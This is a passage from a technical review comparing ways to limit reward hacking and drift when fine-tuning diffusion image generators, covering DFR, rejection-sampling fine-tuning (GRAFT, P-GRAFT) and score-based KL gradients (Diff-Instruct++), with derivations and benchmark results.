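The test metrics partly overlap with the training penalties. The Fréchet version uses features from ConvNeXt-V2, SigLIP2 and CLIP in training, and the drift test applies the same formula to Inception-v3 features. The DreamSim version uses one branch of DreamSim in training, and the diversity test uses another. Passaro and colleagues exclude scores from the same or closely related encoders, which removes the most direct overlap, but the 29% figure is still based on a metric closely related to the quantity that training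 increased.

The MMD version is the cleanest test because it trains on raw latents. Compared with the best RAM setting for each task, it reduced drift by 8% on GenEval and 9% on OCR. It also increased diversity by 13% on GenEval, but there was no clear difference in diversity on OCR.

The drift score may also respond to changes in the sampler. Every model generates its 64 images from the same 64 starting noises. If the pretrained reference images also use these noises, an unchanged model gets a drift of exactly zero, while a model that only changes which noise produces which image gets a positive score. The score would then count some changes that DFR is meant to ignore.

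Passaro and colleagues measure reward hacking by drift and loss of diversity. But drift can be an improvement, as when DPOK's model learned to draw roses instead of whiskey, and a loss of diversity matters only if people want variety. Passaro and colleagues have a good reason not to rely on ImageReward, because it scores each image separately and so doesn't measure diversity. In the first 30 steps of RAM training with β = 1 on GenEval, average ImageReward rose from 0.84 to 1.12 while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179.

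ImageReward can still detect damage to individual images. On OCR, RAM with β = 2 reached the target, but its ImageReward fell from 1.00 to 0.55, which looks like ordinary reward hacking. At β = 4 or 5, the anchor alone prevented that fall, and the DFR models scored about the same. The tests, which include no human ratings, therefore support DFR as a way to preserve variety but give little evidence that it prevents more hacking than a well-chosen anchor weight does.

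### Fine-tuning on selected images

Rejection sampling can draw from the exponential tilt without computing any density. Anil and colleagues restate the classical result that if we keep each image generated by the pretrained model with probability exp([r(x_0) − r_max]/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, the kept images follow the tilt exactly. A trainer can then fine-tune on them with the ordinary denoising objective. However, the method can discard a very large share of the images it generates. At β = 0.1, it keeps an image with a reward 1 below the maximum only about once in 22,000 attempts.

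Practical versions keep a fixed share instead, such as the best K of every M images. Anil and colleagues call these methods GRAFT and prove that the distribution of kept images still maximizes a reshaped reward with a marginal KL penalty. The reshaped reward is β times the log of an image's chance of being kept. When only the best of M images is kept, this is β(M − 1) log F(r), where F(r) is the share of the pretrained model's images with a reward below r. Only the ranking of the images matters, so an extreme score has no more influence than any other top score.

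This selection also bounds marginal KL (own derivation). An image's probability among the kept images is its pretrained probability times its chance of being kept, divided by the overall share kept, K/M. That chance is at most 1, so selection can make an image at most M/K times as likely, and marginal KL is at most log(M/K). For the best 10 of 100, the bound is 2.3 nats.

Selecting the best 10 of 100 images limits exploits much more strictly than a KL cap of 2.3 nats. The cap would allow an exploit that occurs in one in a million images to appear in about 20% of them, while selection allows it in at most one in 100,000. The same limit applies to good images. If a generator draws ten objects correctly 1% of the time, at most 10% of the kept images can be correct. These bounds apply only to the kept images, not to what a network trained on them may produce.

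Anil and colleagues extend the method to partially denoised images. P-GRAFT selects trajectories by the reward of their final images but trains on the noisy images x_t from an intermediate step t. To generate an image, it uses the fine-tuned network down to step t and the pretrained network for the remaining steps. This implicitly penalizes the KL between the fine-tuned and pretrained distributions of x_t. Since both models use the same steps after t, the data processing inequality implies that the marginal KL of the final images is no larger than the KL at x_t.

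Choosing a t with more noise makes x_t less informative about the final reward, but it also makes the score function easier to learn, because the function is closer to that of a plain Gaussian.

In the main experiment, Anil and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2 on VQAScore, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt. The scores below are out of 100 on GenAI-Bench, which also supplied the training prompts:

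| Model | VQAScore |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 66.9 |
| SDXL | 69.7 |
| DDPO | 65.7 |
| GRAFT, best 10 of 100 | 70.5 |
| P-GRAFT, pretrained network for the last quarter | 71.9 |

P-GRAFT also generalised to prompts from other benchmarks. But VQAScore is the training reward, and the comparison does not include drift or diversity. DDPO did worse than the starting model, and adding a KL penalty and other features did not help it much. Since reinforcement learning has raised rewards in many other experiments, the comparison is weak evidence that a marginal KL penalty works better than a path penalty.

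An experiment on page layouts measured drift as the Fréchet distance to held-out layouts. GRAFT reduced the misalignment of page elements from 0.094 to 0.064, while the distance rose from 8.32 to 10.68. P-GRAFT reduced misalignment further, to 0.053, and the distance rose less, to 9.91. On molecules, P-GRAFT raised the share of stable structures from 90.5% to 92.6%, while GRAFT reached only 90.8% with nine times as many sampling rounds.

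Jena and colleagues recommend following the pretrained model in the early steps and the fine-tuned one in the late steps, but P-GRAFT does the opposite. When Anil and colleagues tried fine-tuning only the late steps, the results were much worse. The rewards may explain the disagreement. Early steps largely determine whether an image has the right objects, which VQAScore measures, whereas Jena and colleagues wanted to improve details without losing variety.

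### Gradients from two scores

One-step generators turn noise z into an image x_0 = g_θ(z) in a single network run. Developers usually make them by distillation, training them to imitate a slower diffusion model. These generators have no random denoising steps, so a trainer cannot compute a path KL by adding up the KLs of each step. Computing the image density directly would require the determinant of an enormous matrix of derivatives, which *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) describes as intractable.

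Luo (2024), in *Diff-Instruct++*, uses the fact that the gradient of marginal KL requires only scores:

∇_θ KL(p_θ ‖ p_pre) = E_z{ [∇ log p_θ(x_0) − ∇ log p_pre(x_0)] · ∂x_0/∂θ }

Changing the weights affects log p_θ(x_0) both by moving the image and by changing the density function. The second effect averages to zero because total probability stays at 1, so only the effect of moving the image remains.

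The pretrained diffusion model supplies one of the scores. The generator outputs only images, so the other score has to come from an extra network. Luo starts with a copy of the pretrained model and trains it to denoise noised versions of the generator's images. The copy thereby learns the score of the generator's current distribution. Each generator update changes that distribution, so training alternates between the generator and the copy.

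A fine-tuned diffusion model has its own score network, but the network's output is the score of the distribution of generated images only if the model's velocities are correct for those images. Training a separate score network on the generated images avoids this assumption and could also help estimate marginal KL.

If the extra network lags behind the fine-tuned model, the penalty is too weak. Suppose the pretrained images are standard normal, fine-tuning has shifted them by m, and the extra network has learned only half the shift. The estimated score difference is then m/2 instead of m, which is equivalent to halving β (own derivation). If the extra network kept its pretrained weights, there would be no penalty.

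In *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address this lag in four-step generators by requiring the extra network's predictions at nearby noise levels to agree. This makes the network's estimates less noisy when it gets few updates. *Reinforcing Few-Step Diffusion Models via Shadow Posterior Matching* (2026) trains the extra network on images that the generator has already made for its reward update, so tracking the generator requires no additional sampling.

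In Diff-Instruct++, Luo adds noise to both distributions in the marginal KL and integrates the resulting KL over noise levels, because scores are hard to learn on clean images. Adding the same noise to both distributions cannot increase their KL, so with weights that sum to 1 this penalty is a lower bound on marginal KL, whereas path KL is an upper bound. If fine-tuning shifts a Gaussian image distribution by one standard deviation s, marginal KL is 0.5 nats for any s. The penalty, averaged evenly over t from 0 to 1, is 0.25 nats at s = 1, 0.06 at s = 0.1 and 0.007 at s = 0.01 (own calculation, using the flow mixture). Like MMD, it can be very small even when fine texture changes.

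Luo trained a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward. As the reward's weight rose from 0 to 1,000, average ImageReward rose from 0.29 to 0.82 and the aesthetic score from 5.26 to 5.78. CLIPScore, which measures agreement with the prompt, fell slightly from 30.64 to 30.30. Luo did not measure drift or diversity, so the results show that the method can raise the reward but not how well the penalty preserves the pretrained distribution.

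### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Quantity controlled | Estimator | Extra cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPOK | Path KL | Closed formula for each step | One pretrained-network run per step | Upper bound on marginal KL, if the five conditions hold |
| DFR, MMD or Fréchet | Distance between image distributions | Generated and pretrained images | 35–62% more time to reach the same reward | No limit in nats |
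| DFR, DreamSim | Similarity of images for one prompt | Generated images | 1–42% more time to reach the same reward | No limit on drift |
| GRAFT, best K of M | Marginal KL, with a reshaped reward | Selection by reward | M/K generated images for each one kept | Kept images at most M/K times as common; none for the trained network |
| P-GRAFT | KL at x_t | Selection by final reward | As for GRAFT | Marginal KL no larger than KL at x_t |
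| Diff-Instruct++ | KL averaged over noise levels | Difference between two scores | Training a second diffusion network | No upper bound on marginal KL |
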